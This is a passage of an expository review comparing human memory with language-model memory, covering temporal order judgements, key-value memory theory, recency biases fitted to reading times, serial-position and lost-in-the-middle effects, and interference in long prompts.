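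Their 2024 report included a test closer to the reader's situation. The researchers trained two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on the text of the books and then asked about order without including the text in the prompt. The training did not affect accuracy. They concluded that a model's memory for its prompt is more like human working memory with an enormous capacity, because the model can attend directly to everything in the prompt. The 2026 paper calls the models' ability "episodic-like", but the earlier objection still applies.

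A second problem is that nobody gave the shuffled novel to people. Pink and colleagues considered this infeasible, which is understandable for such a long book. But in the behavioural data, only the shuffling can distinguish a time signal from reasoning about the story, so we can make that distinction only for the models. The scrambled-film experiment suggests that people would be drawn towards the story's order. Readers and models could therefore produce similar curves in different ways.

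The existing data might provide a first check on whether readers rely on the plot. If they do, they should do better on pairs that are easy to order from their content than on other pairs the same distance apart. Researchers could estimate how easy each pair is by asking people who have never read the book to order the same pairs. Pink and colleagues name closer agreement between people and models on individual pairs as a goal for future work.

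Serre and Pavlick (2025) argue in *From Prediction to Understanding* that a mechanism found in a model can be useful to brain science even if the brain works differently, as long as it leads to testable hypotheses. Several experiments could test the hypothesis discussed here.

The most obvious test would be to have one group read a short story, instead of a novel, in its normal order and another group read it in shuffled blocks, then ask both groups which passages they had read first. If people have a usable time signal, the shuffled group should still be more accurate for passages they read further apart, but not if they rely entirely on the plot.

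In another experiment, some readers could stop for a week between two passages that are 5,000 words apart, while others read straight through. The break should make the order of the passages easier to judge if readers rely on a signal that tracks elapsed time, but it should make no difference if the signal tracks only the amount of text, as in the models. Both groups would forget details of the story over time, so the experimenter would need to test them after the same average delay.

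Boundaries between parts of the story might also help to distinguish the theories. In *Ordering Our World*, Skowronski, Ritchie and colleagues had 39 students write down events from 21 successive periods of high school and early college. Four to six weeks later, the students judged the order of 200 pairs of their own events. They were faster and more accurate when the events were further apart in time. They also did better when one event was from high school and the other from college, even with the time between events held constant. Labels such as "when I was in college" would produce that advantage, but a smooth time signal alone would not.

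An experimenter could look for the same advantage at chapter or scene boundaries in a novel. The result might be hard to interpret, because *Pattern integration and differentiation* notes that some studies have found better memory for order across event boundaries and others have found worse.

Recordings from the brain could test the mechanism more directly. In *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024) report that neurons in the hippocampus, which is essential for episodic memory, and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex encode the temporal structure of experience. Neurons could encode which events follow which without signalling when each one occurred. To look for a timing signal, researchers could record from these regions while someone listens to a shuffled story and check for activity that changes steadily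 with time. They could then replay a passage and check whether the activity from its first presentation returns before the person answers. If people use the signal, errors should be most common when the returning activity corresponds to the wrong order.

Even that result would be more like a successful probe than like the interventions on Llama, because it wouldn't show that people need the signal. To show that, researchers would have to disrupt the signal without also damaging memory for the passage itself.

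### Memory as keys and values

Pink and colleagues take their general framework from *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025). A key-value memory works like an attention head. It compares a query with each item's key and returns a weighted average of the items' values, which hold their content. Gershman and colleagues compare the keys to a book's index, which helps readers find information but doesn't contain the information itself. They propose that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, stores values.

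The theory makes three main claims about human memory. The first is that people forget mostly because they fail to retrieve memories that are still there. Gershman and colleagues cite an experiment by Richard Shiffrin in which people studied a series of lists and then recalled the one before the last. How well they did depended on the length of that list, not the length of the one that followed it. If new items had pushed out old ones, a longer final list should have made recall worse. In another study, people remembered fewer of the locations they had learned as time passed, but they remembered those locations as precisely as before.

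The second claim is that keys and values have different forms because keys should be easy to tell apart, while values should preserve content. When people learn overlapping routes, their hippocampal activity at the shared locations gradually becomes less similar, which would help keep the routes distinct.

The third claim is that people can use keys but cannot report what is in them. This might explain why someone can be sure that she knows a name without being able to produce it. People can also judge whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give the answer.

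Most of this evidence is older than the theory, so it shows that the theory fits known results. Some of it fits other theories equally well. For example, the idea that the hippocampus is an index to memories in the neocortex long predates the comparison with transformers. Gershman and colleagues call the connections they draw speculative. They offer a new prediction, that the separation between similar memories should be reversible, and say nobody had yet tested it.

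The claim that people can't report keys raises a difficulty for temporal context reinstatement. Gershman and colleagues mention models in which memories get slowly changing addresses, so events close in time have similar keys. If the time signal existed only in the keys, a reader could use it to find a passage but could not report when she had read it. To answer a question about order, she would also need time information in the values, or would have to infer the order from the story. In the Llama models, the code that Pink and colleagues found is in the values.

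An earlier comparison concerned how the brain represents position. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) gave a transformer position codes that it updated from one step to the next. The transformer developed units resembling the place cells and grid cells already found in animals. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location, and grid cells fire at locations that form a regular hexagonal pattern. Gershman and colleagues explain that the transformer is closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus, and that an ordinary transformer's fixed position codes would not have produced these patterns.

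This result concerns firing patterns during navigation, not how people judge the order of events, but it suggests that the brain's position code should adapt to the structure of what it represents. Gershman and colleagues also discuss a rival model, Vector-HaSH, in which the hippocampus attaches memories to a fixed scaffold. That model fits the finding that grid cells keep the same relations to one another in different environments.

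The time code in Llama has something in common with both accounts, because the model apparently learned it in training but used the same direction for random nouns, parliamentary debate and a shuffled novel. To see which account fits people better, researchers could compare brain activity during a story with a single plot and a story that alternates between two plots. A fixed scaffold should represent position the same way in both stories, while an adaptive code might represent each plot separately.

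## How people and models predict repeated text

A person who reads the same paragraph twice will remember some of its words the second time, but a language model with both copies in its prompt can predict nearly every word of the second copy. This difference matters to psycholinguists, who study how people process language, because they often use a model's next-word probabilities to estimate what a reader expects. Several groups have tried to make models forget more like people do, mostly by weakening the models' attention to distant text, but their results conflict.

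### Why researchers use language models to study reading

People read predictable words faster, so researchers need a measure of how predictable each word is. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes three. In the cloze task, people see the start of a sentence and supply the next word. The more people supply a word, the more predictable it is. But people almost never supply many words, and comparing two of these reliably could take millions of participants. An n-gram model counts how often a word follows the previous few words in a large body of text, and ignores any earlier words. Language models can use a much longer context and handle sequences that never occurred in their training text.

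To test a model, researchers first predict reading times from simple properties such as word length and frequency. They then add the model's surprisal and measure the improvement:

ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it.

A higher ΔLL means surprisal explains the reading times better. The times come from eye tracking or from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each word.

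In early studies, models that predicted text better also had a higher ΔLL. From about 2022, researchers found the reverse with larger models trained on more text. Oh and Linzen attribute this to two kinds of superhuman memory. Models retain facts from training that many readers never knew, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace, and they have near-perfect access to the text they are processing. Repeated text is a good way to study the second kind.

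### The repeated-passage experiment

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, showed 100 people five passages from spoken stories. Each passage was roughly 40 to 100 words long and appeared two to four times in a row. People saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each. The display stopped about every 13 words, and they had ten seconds to type the next word with the previous ten words in view. The researchers gave the same text to the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

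For the passage analysed in detail, the correlation between human and model accuracy across words fell from 0.87 at the first presentation to 0.24 at the second and 0.05 at the third. People improved modestly each time, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single exposure.

Some of the fall in correlation is a ceiling effect. If a model gets nearly every word right, its accuracy barely varies between words and can't correlate strongly with anything. The gap in accuracy between people and models is therefore better evidence of a difference in memory than the fall in correlation is. People fell behind even though they saw the correct word after each mistake and even though half of each person's prompts came at the same places in every presentation.

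Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times*, found a similar mismatch in eye movements. They recorded 360 people who read ten articles and then reread two of them. When the researchers put the first copy of a paragraph in a model's prompt, surprisal on the second copy fell almost to zero and had essentially no power to predict rereading times. Surprisal calculated without the first copy still predicted those times, though less well than it predicted first-reading times. Readers evidently still slowed down for words that had been hard to predict the first time. The result held across 30 models with up to 70 billion parameters, so it isn't specific to GPT-2.

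### Tracing the copying and weakening it

Vaidya and colleagues examined GPT-2's attention to find the source of its advantage. When a 65-word passage repeats, an induction head should attend to the word 64 positions back, the one that followed the current word last time. This pattern appeared sharply in layer 6 of 12 and continued in every later layer.

To make the model forget, they added a recency bias to the attention scores in one layer. For a token k positions back, the bias was

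b(k) = α · k^(−exp(β)).

Each head had its own α and β, which set the strength of the bias and how quickly the bias fades with distance, respectively. The researchers chose a power law because human memory often declines that way. They fitted α and β to make the model's accuracy on one passage resemble people's, then tested the result on the other four.

The bias is added before the softmax, so the attention weights do not follow a power law. In an example from the paper, α is 0.373 and β is 0.0049. Before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, this bias raises the weight by 45% for the previous token, 4% for a token ten back and 0.6% for a token 64 back. The bias boosts the last few words but is almost the same for text 100 words back and text 500 words back.

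The repair worked fairly well. The bias in layer 6 reduced error on held-out prompts from the fitted passage by 40.4% on average. On the other passages, the correlation with people rose by about 0.2 for repeated presentations and fell by about 0.03 for the first presentation.

However, the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on new, non-repeating stories rose by more than 40%, as if it had to choose among over 40% more equally likely words. Biasing layer 9 instead raised perplexity by only about 15% and improved the match on repeated text the most, so Vaidya and colleagues considered it the best layer to modify.

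They had expected the bias to help only in layers 6 to 12, where they had found induction-like attention, but it helped at least slightly in every layer. They suggest that other mechanisms may contribute to the copying, or that changes in early layers may disrupt the input to the induction heads. The layer 6 bias also moved attention towards the current token and away from every other kind of target they measured, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the induction heads. Ablating only those heads would have been a better test.

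The improved correlation also doesn't show that the model now retrieves the same words people remember. Within a repeated passage, every word's previous copy is the same distance back, so a bias that depends only on distance can't explain why people remember one word and forget another. A simpler possibility is that the bias suppressed copying, so the model's predictions again depended more on the words' ordinary predictability, which had matched people well at the first presentation.

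Induction heads may also affect how well models predict ordinary reading. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that on most of their datasets, fit to reading times (ΔLL) peaked at about the point in training when induction heads and heads that track grammatical relations emerged, then declined. Ablating individual heads had mixed effects, and fit also declined in a one-layer model, which can't form induction heads. But discouraging specialised heads from forming during training reduced the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the emergence of these heads changes what the model learns afterwards, which would explain why ablating them later doesn't reliably restore the fit.

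### Training models to forget

Vaidya and colleagues added their bias to a model that had learned to predict text without it. In *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) asked whether a model would fit reading times better if it were trained with the bias from the start. They used ALiBi, the scheme that prevented two-layer models from solving the N-back task. ALiBi subtracts m·(t−s) from position t's attention score for position s, which multiplies the attention weight by e^(−m(t−s)) before rescaling.

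The slope m differs between heads in the same model, so some heads lose access to earlier text much faster than others. At 20 tokens back, a head with a slope of 1/4 keeps 0.7% of the original weight, while one with a slope of 1/256 keeps 92%.

Clark and colleagues trained small two-layer models on about two billion tokens and tested them on six sets of reading times. They compared ALiBi with a bias that Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli proposed in 2024. Without any bias, the total ΔLL was 2149.

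| Recency bias | ΔLL, bias added after training | ΔLL, bias present during training |
|---|---|---|
| De Varda and Marelli's bias | 2131 | 2115 |
| ALiBi, same slope (1/4) in every head | 2076 | 2277 |
| ALiBi, different slope in each head | 2088 | 2553 |

Only using ALiBi during training helped, and it helped most when the slopes differed across heads. In that model, heads with steep slopes attended more to a verb's subject or object, which is usually close by. Heads with gentler slopes contributed relatively more when a pronoun referred to an earlier noun.

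De Varda and Marelli reported that their decay bias improved fit, but with their best settings it boosts only the current token and treats all earlier text alike. Clark and colleagues give the bias as e^(−λk) with λ = 82.86, which equals 1 for the current token (k = 0) and about 10^(−36) for the one before (k = 1).

The ALiBi result also needs some caution. About 60% of the gain came from a single dataset, in which 14 people read an Agatha Christie novel. The models trained with ALiBi lacked the original model's rotary position encoding, so they differed from it in two ways. The best ALiBi model also predicted text better than the original, which usually improves ΔLL at this small scale, so the gain may have little to do with human-like forgetting.

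In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) reached nearly the opposite result. After the softmax, they multiplied the attention weights by a retention value that fell with distance as a power law, with the same fixed decay in every head. They trained the models on either 10 million or 100 million words, amounts comparable to what a child hears. Ten pairs of models differed only in whether they had this decay.

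Decay that began with the most recent token made the models worse at predicting text. They produced many spelling errors, probably because a single word can span several tokens. Thamma and Heilbron then added a buffer that kept the last five or ten tokens intact, like people's brief sensory memory of what they have just heard. With the buffer, forgetting improved the models' predictions slightly. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair, rose by 1.0 percentage points with the smaller training set and 2.3 with the larger.

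But the models' fit to human reading times got worse. For self-paced reading, ΔLL fell by 176 with the smaller training set and 98 with the larger, and it also fell for eye tracking. The familiar explanations for this kind of mismatch, superhuman knowledge and excessive memorisation, don't apply here. The models were trained on far too little text to have superhuman knowledge. The fit worsened most for rare words, but the models did not systematically underestimate how long people spend on them, as they would if they had memorised too much.

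Thamma and Heilbron suggest that the conflict with Clark and colleagues comes from ALiBi, whose slopes differ between heads and can let a head draw on far more text than human working memory holds. They also call those slopes trainable, though Clark and colleagues fixed them in advance. The two studies also used different training texts and applied the decay at different points in the calculation, so they can't identify the cause on their own.

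### Comparing kinds of forgetting

In *Beyond Static and Linear* (August 2026), Bu, Yang and colleagues made a larger comparison. They trained models with two or four layers on three bodies of text, which gave six settings. In each, they compared an ordinary transformer with versions that used several kinds of restricted attention. None of the restricted versions fitted reading times significantly better than the ordinary transformer in any setting.

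ALiBi did better than the ordinary transformer in only two settings, both with four layers. It did worse in all three two-layer settings, including one with two billion tokens from the same source Clark and colleagues used. This weakens the earlier finding, although the architecture and the number of passes through the text differed. Bu and colleagues also used a stricter test that accounted for differences between readers and texts.

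Two of their mechanisms let the content of the text affect forgetting. In the first, the Forgetting Transformer, each token u has a learned value f(u) between 0 and 1. Before rescaling, the model multiplies the attention weight from position t to position s by

f(s+1) · f(s+2) · … · f(t).

ALiBi is the special case in which every token has the same value f and so causes the same amount of forgetting. The product is then f^(t−s), which corresponds to an ALiBi slope of −log f. When the values differ, some tokens can leave earlier material nearly intact while others largely block access to it.

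The second mechanism, stick-breaking attention, reduces the weight on a token when a more recent token also matches the head's query. This is closer to what psychologists mean by interference, which depends on how similar the competing items are. The Forgetting Transformer's values depend on the intervening words but not on whether those words resemble the target.

One of these two mechanisms ranked first in five of the six settings. The Forgetting Transformer did better than ALiBi in all six and stick-breaking attention in four, but the differences were not significant. These results are a reason to study content-dependent forgetting further, but only weak evidence that people forget this way.

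*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve forgetting. Readers usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds. According to Michaelov and Levy, this is often too little time to combine the word with everything that came before, so readers may base much of their prediction on just the last word or two. In the paper's data, reading times correlated best with a word's frequency and its probability given the previous word, and adding more context lowered the correlation. A recency bias might therefore improve a model's fit to reading times by making its predictions more like those of an n-gram model.

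If so, models that can see only the last few tokens should predict reading times well. Bu and colleagues tested models whose attention in each layer covered two, three or five tokens, and all of them fitted reading times significantly worse than the ordinary transformer. This doesn't settle the question, because Michaelov and Levy reported simple correlations, while Bu and colleagues first accounted for word length and frequency. Much of the advantage of short contexts may come from word frequency.

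### Whether a simple decay is enough

These studies give little support to the idea that one fixed decay with distance can make a transformer forget like a person. A decay fitted to people's guesses brought the model's predictions closer to theirs on repeated passages, but similar restrictions sometimes improved and sometimes worsened predictions of reading times on ordinary text. Reading times are also an indirect test of memory, because any change to a model's surprisal can affect how well it predicts them.

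Human forgetting is also selective, in that people tend to lose the exact wording of a sentence but keep its meaning, whereas a decay in attention weakens everything a head could copy from a distant position, both wording and meaning. A model could compensate by carrying a summary forward in more recent positions. Thamma and Heilbron suggest that forgetting might encourage a model to learn such abstractions, but they did not look inside their models to check.

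Other researchers limit capacity instead of adding decay. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes a model that can retrieve little at a time, so it has to learn which earlier words are most useful for prediction. Wang and colleagues imposed a four-note limit on newer models, which similarly makes them select what to keep. The limit brought Llama 3 8B's scores on factual questions about a passage closer to people's but made no difference for Claude Opus 4.6.

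Oh and Linzen also recommend returning to recurrent models, which have to compress earlier text into a state of fixed size. Mamba, a modern example, sets a "timestep" for each word. A larger timestep makes the model discard more of its old state and take in more of the new word. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, found that the timesteps in one layer explained 22% of the variance in self-paced reading times, about as much as GPT-2's surprisal. In a smaller Mamba model, though, the timesteps added only about one percentage point once the researchers accounted for surprisal, word length and frequency. The result is correlational, and large timesteps often occur at the start of a sentence, so it doesn't show that readers forget earlier text when Mamba discards its old state.

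More direct evidence would have to come from reading experiments designed to test memory. Oh and Linzen propose texts that require readers to recall a name or a short list, with different amounts of text in between. Researchers could adapt the repeated-passage task in the same way, varying the distance between two copies of a passage and, separately, how closely the text between them resembles the passage. If forgetting depends only on distance, people should make no more mistakes after similar text than after unrelated text of the same length. If interference matters, they should make more mistakes after similar text, and their wrong guesses should often come from that text.

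## Primacy, recency and interference in long inputs

When people recall a list of words, they remember the first few and the last few best, so a graph of recall against list position is U-shaped. Psychologists call this graph the serial-position curve, the advantage of the first words primacy, and the advantage of the last words recency. Language models can show a similar curve when they have to find a fact in a long prompt, and several groups have asked whether the causes are similar.

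### Two explanations of the human curve

Bennet Murdock published the classic free-recall data in 1962. *RECAPP-XPR*, a paper on testing memory by smartphone, reports that people usually start recalling a long list with one of the last words. This order fits the shape of the serial position curve.

The traditional explanation involves two memory stores. The last few words are still in a small short-term store when the test begins, so people can report them from there. The first few words get more rehearsal, because a person can repeat the first word alone until the second arrives, then both together. This makes early words more likely to reach long-term memory. Words in the middle have neither advantage.

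If this is right, emptying the short-term store should remove recency and leave primacy alone. Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz tested this in 1966 by having participants do a distracting task between the list and the test. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* reports that the participants were Army enlisted men who studied lists of 15 words. The filled delay eliminated recency and had almost no effect on primacy.

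In 1974, Robert Bjork and William Whitten challenged the two-store account by putting a distracting task after every word, including the last. The short-term store should again have been empty at the test, but the recency effect came back. *Long-Term Recency in Anterograde Amnesia* recounts how support for the account then dwindled.

The main rival explanation uses a single mechanism, the drifting context described in the section on free recall. The context at the time of the test most closely resembles the context of the last word, so it cues that word best. Suppose each step of drift multiplies the resemblance by 0.71, and a distracting task causes five steps.

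| Task | Match for the last word | Match for the word before it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate test | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Distraction after the list only | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Distraction after every word | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

If recall depends on the difference between matches, as it does under a softmax, a delay nearly removes recency, and distraction between the words restores much of it. If only the ratio mattered, a delay would have no effect, because it shrinks both matches by the same factor. Sederberg, Howard and Kahana's *A Context-Based Theory of Recency and Contiguity in Free Recall* (2008) develops a full model of this kind, in which the words race to be recalled. The model reproduces the results of all three tasks.

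The short-term store still has defenders. Davelaar, Haarmann and colleagues (2006), in *Semantic similarity dissociates short- from long-term recency effects*, gave 119 students lists of weakly related pairs, such as "light, candle". In their model, two related words in the store strengthen each other, which helps the first word of a pair more than the second, so recall should zigzag along the list. Distraction between the words should remove the zigzag, because it keeps the two words from being in the store together. The results confirmed both predictions. Sederberg and colleagues reply that a context model can also produce differences between short-term and long-term recency.

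Four experiments in Glenberg's *A two-process account of long-term serial position effects* directly support the rehearsal explanation of primacy. Making it harder for people to rehearse the first pairs of words reduced primacy and left recency unchanged.

### Lost in the middle

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models long prompts and varied the position of the information needed to answer a question. Accuracy was highest when the information was near the beginning or end and dropped when it was near the middle. They called this "lost in the middle", and researchers soon compared it with human memory. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, print the model and human curves side by side.

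Not every model shows the U shape, though. Salvatore and colleagues cite evidence that it weakens in larger models. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Semantics* that even models of similar size can have quite different position effects. In 5,000 random prompts, they repeated one token several times and measured how strongly each model predicted the tokens that had followed the earlier copies. Mistral's predictions were strongest for tokens that followed the latest copies, and Falcon-Mamba's for tokens that followed the earliest. Gemma's were strongest for those in the middle when there were few copies and for those at the end when there were many.

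In a second test, they hid five three-token "episodes" in a prompt, with 200 random tokens between them. The episodes shared the same second token but differed in their first and third, for example B-A-H and X-A-M. If the prompt ends with X-A, the model should predict M. This resembles the task with distraction after every word. The paper's abstract reports the weakest retrieval for episodes in the middle, but the detailed results mostly describe recency, with the strongest retrieval near the end in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma.

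Position still affected recall in the leading models of 2025, but to very different degrees. In a study described below, when a prompt contained a long series of values for the same item, GPT-5 was much better at reporting the first value than the latest, while Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models, and a position curve from 2023 is a poor guide to how they behave.

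### How the architecture favours some positions

Causal masking, the rule that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, gives early tokens more influence. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain that from the second layer onwards, tokens attend to vectors that already mix in information from earlier tokens. Later tokens can therefore draw on the first token both directly and through the tokens in between.

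For example, suppose a prompt has three tokens and each position always attends equally to the tokens available to it. The table gives each token's share of the vector at the third position.

| Model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, half attention and half residual stream | 32% | 24% | 44% |

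Wu and colleagues proved that, with attention alone and under mild conditions, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as depth increases. They also trained small attention-only networks on a retrieval task in which the answer was equally likely to appear at any position. The networks still favoured early positions, and deeper networks favoured them more strongly.

Position encodings pull the other way when they weaken attention to distant tokens, as ALiBi does by design. For a token x positions back, Wu and colleagues derived a combined influence proportional, up to constant factors, to

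C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx),

where m is ALiBi's slope and C(t + x, x) counts the routes that information can take through t + 1 layers. The influence peaks at about x = t/(e^m − 1). With the slope of 0.8 used in their experiments, the peak is less than two tokens back when t is 2 and about eight back when t is 10. A curve with one peak at an intermediate distance is close to the opposite of a U, so these two forces don't explain the lost-in-the-middle pattern by themselves.

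The missing piece may be the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. The last row of the table includes it, and a small U appears. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, made this argument in general form. They write each layer's effect as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA,

where A holds the attention weights (adjusted, in some models, for what the heads copy), I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the share due to attention. They estimated λ separately for each layer of pretrained models. Across 30 combinations of model and text, their predictions of how much each position influenced the output were far closer to the measured values than those of the attention-only theory, with an average error of 0.09 instead of 0.62. They also proved that the first token takes over completely in an infinitely deep model only if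 the values of λ add up to infinity.

This is good evidence about how much a token influences the output, but a token can have influence without helping the model find the right answer. The theory also doesn't separate architecture from training as cleanly as its name suggests, because the attention weights in the calculation come from trained models.

Another proposed cause is the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of many heads' attention although it carries little meaning. It is usually the first token in the prompt. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted whole attention layers containing strong sinks, in models they had trained on memory tasks. In free recall, accuracy fell most for the first word but usually fell across the rest of the list too. The disruption had no significant effect when the models only had to recall the last few words. Disrupting a whole layer removes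 much more than the sink, but in a further test, disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage, so the first token does seem to have a special role.

These causes have at best loose human counterparts. Masking is a little like rehearsal, since both give early items extra processing as later ones arrive. But the mask is fixed, whereas people can stop rehearsing, which reduces primacy. ALiBi's penalty has the same exponential form as the fading match between contexts in the first table, but an engineer chose that form, and with ALiBi, recalling an item doesn't bring back an earlier state. Attention sinks have no obvious human equivalent. People remember the first few words of a list well, but a sink can form on a token that nobody would need to remember.

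Attention can't fully explain the U-shaped curve, because RecurrentGemma, which relies mainly on a recurrent state, had one in the first test by Bajaj and colleagues.

### What training rewards

Salvatore and colleagues propose that position effects are an adaptation to what a model has to retrieve during training. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. The tasks were free recall and running span, in which the model had to output only the last one to seven words.

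Models trained on free recall had near-perfect accuracy and recalled the list from the beginning forward. Primacy showed up in where they started, since accuracy hardly varied. Running-span training produced recency. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy was U-shaped across list positions. The Llama model remained almost perfect but began its recall from both ends.

The recency result is close to circular, because the model was trained to report only the last seven words. Primacy is more interesting, since free recall rewarded every position equally. To test whether primacy depended on processing the list from left to right, the researchers trained two other kinds of model. A recurrent network also began recall at the start of the list, but T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, began anywhere in it.

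Wu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on training data. Their small networks showed the U-shaped curve only when some answers in the training data came from the first position and others from the last, not when the data favoured one position or none. They point out that nobody knows how often natural language requires information from each position, so neither study establishes that ordinary text causes position effects in large models.

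This is nevertheless the closest match to a human explanation. In 1989 John Anderson and Robert Milson argued that people forget older information because they are less likely to need it. Later work found that human forgetting follows the rate at which items reappear in news articles, emails and social media posts. For primacy, Qiong Zhang, who co-wrote *Lost in the Middle*, and two colleagues concluded in 2021 that favouring the beginning is the best strategy when every word on a list counts equally. In Marr's terms, the match is at the computational level, and the steps involved may be entirely different.

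### When the same item keeps changing

Position and similarity interact when a prompt contains several versions of the same fact. Suppose a series of messages gives the room for a meeting as 12, then 30, then 47. Someone asked for the current room may answer 12 or 30 because older information interferes with recall of newer information, which psychologists call proactive interference. In retroactive interference, newer information interferes with recall of older information, so someone asked for the original room may answer 30 or 47.

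*Unable to Forget*, by Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun, measures proactive interference in language models. Each prompt gave 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", a series of changing values in mixed order. The models then had to report the latest value for each category. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in line with its logarithm:

accuracy ≈ a − b · log(number of values).

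Each doubling of the number of values therefore lowered performance by about the same number of percentage points, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200.

Accuracy also fell when prompt length was fixed but the models had to report more of the categories, so longer prompts aren't the only reason for the decline. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with all 46. Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped, and the errors then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the model had apparently already answered the question, followed by a new request and the remaining values. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values as it normally did with 30 to 45.

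Wang and Sun conclude that resistance to interference measures a model's working-memory capacity. They note that people with a larger working memory resist proactive interference better, that larger models do too, and that every way of adding load produced a similar decline in accuracy. In earlier human experiments, by contrast, accuracy levelled off as old values accumulated, and they attribute this to people's ability to detach outdated values.

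The working-memory conclusion goes too far. A correlation between two abilities in people doesn't make one a measure of the other in a model, and the study did not test people on the same task. The similar declines could also have different causes. One experiment lengthened each value by joining up to 40 words, and every model's accuracy fell below 40% with ten-word values. But the answer had to match exactly, so a model that copied each word correctly 90% of the time would get a ten-word value right only 35% of the time, even if no shared capacity were running out.

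### The first value against the latest

If a single capacity were limiting performance, models that resist proactive interference should also resist retroactive interference. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested both kinds in 39 models. They used a similar stream of 46 changing categories for both tests and varied only whether they asked for the first value or the latest.

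With three values per category, accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Each model's score was the area under its accuracy curve, on a logarithmic scale with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first value. The average gap was 69.5 points, or 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps.

| Model | Score for the first value | Score for the latest value |
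|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

The two scores correlated at only 0.21, which is evidence against a single capacity. Model size explained 49% of the variation in scores for the first value but only 6% for the latest. The 6% conflicts with the 26% in *Unable to Forget*. Chattaraj and Raj suggest this is because their sample included more models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Many of the sizes are also estimates, because companies don't publish them.

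Some of the scores look suspicious. A model that was always right with three values and always wrong with ten or more would score

½ × 100 × (log₁₀ 11 − log₁₀ 4) ≈ 22.0,

which is exactly what both o1 and o4-mini scored for the latest value. Yet o1 could name the first of 300 values every time. A collapse at ten looks more like a problem with the answer format or the scoring than like interference, much as in some of the N-back results. At 200 or more values, accuracy on the latest value also swung between above 85% and below 5% from one sequence to the next. The researchers interpret this as a contest for attention that one side wins outright, but a model that misread the question or the format on some trials would look the same. Such failures could inflate the average gap, though they would not readily explain why all 39 models lean the same way.

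Chattaraj and Raj describe the result as the reverse of the usual human pattern, in which new learning disrupts old memories more than old memories disrupt new learning. They acknowledge that the human pattern depends on the task and that a lot of earlier learning can reverse it. Their own task involved a lot of earlier learning, with 300 values for each of 46 categories, and they did not test people. The first values also seem to have been easier to find, because they came together at the start of the stream, one per category, while the latest values were mixed in with other updates. A fair comparison would need people and models to do the same short task.

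The paper suggests that later values blur the first because smaller models have less room to represent many values separately, so adding parameters helps. It suggests that models do worse on the latest value because masking and attention sinks favour early positions, which adding parameters doesn't change. The paper calls these accounts "post-hoc and unconfirmed by attention probing", and says that the behavioural data cannot rule out a single mechanism. The errors don't separate the two processes very well either, since models gave another value from the right category in 56% of their errors on the latest value and 46% of those on the first. Attention sinks are a particularly doubtful explanation because the first token of a prompt is normally part of the instructions, not one of the values.

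Bajaj and colleagues come closer to a causal test. When they ablated induction heads, the models often spread their predictions across the endings of all five episodes instead of choosing the right one. This suggests that induction heads help models choose among competing endings, although removing 50 or 100 random heads sometimes caused disruption too. Researchers could test the proposed cause of the asymmetry by weakening attention to early positions in an open model. If the proposed cause is right, accuracy on the latest value should rise and accuracy on the first should fall.

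### Why N-back errors look different

In the N-back task, models tend to confuse the target with nearby letters, and their errors lean towards recent items. Here they often return much older values. This difference is partly due to the tasks themselves, because when the target is the latest value, any wrong value from the same category must be older. It is more useful to compare how far the wrong items are from the target.

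On that measure, the amount of competing material may explain much of the difference. *Unable to Forget* reports that when each category had few values, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the target, as in N-back. With more values per category, the wrong answers spread further back. At the highest loads, many came from the very beginning and others had never appeared in the prompt. An N-back sequence of 24 letters is much closer to the low end of this range.

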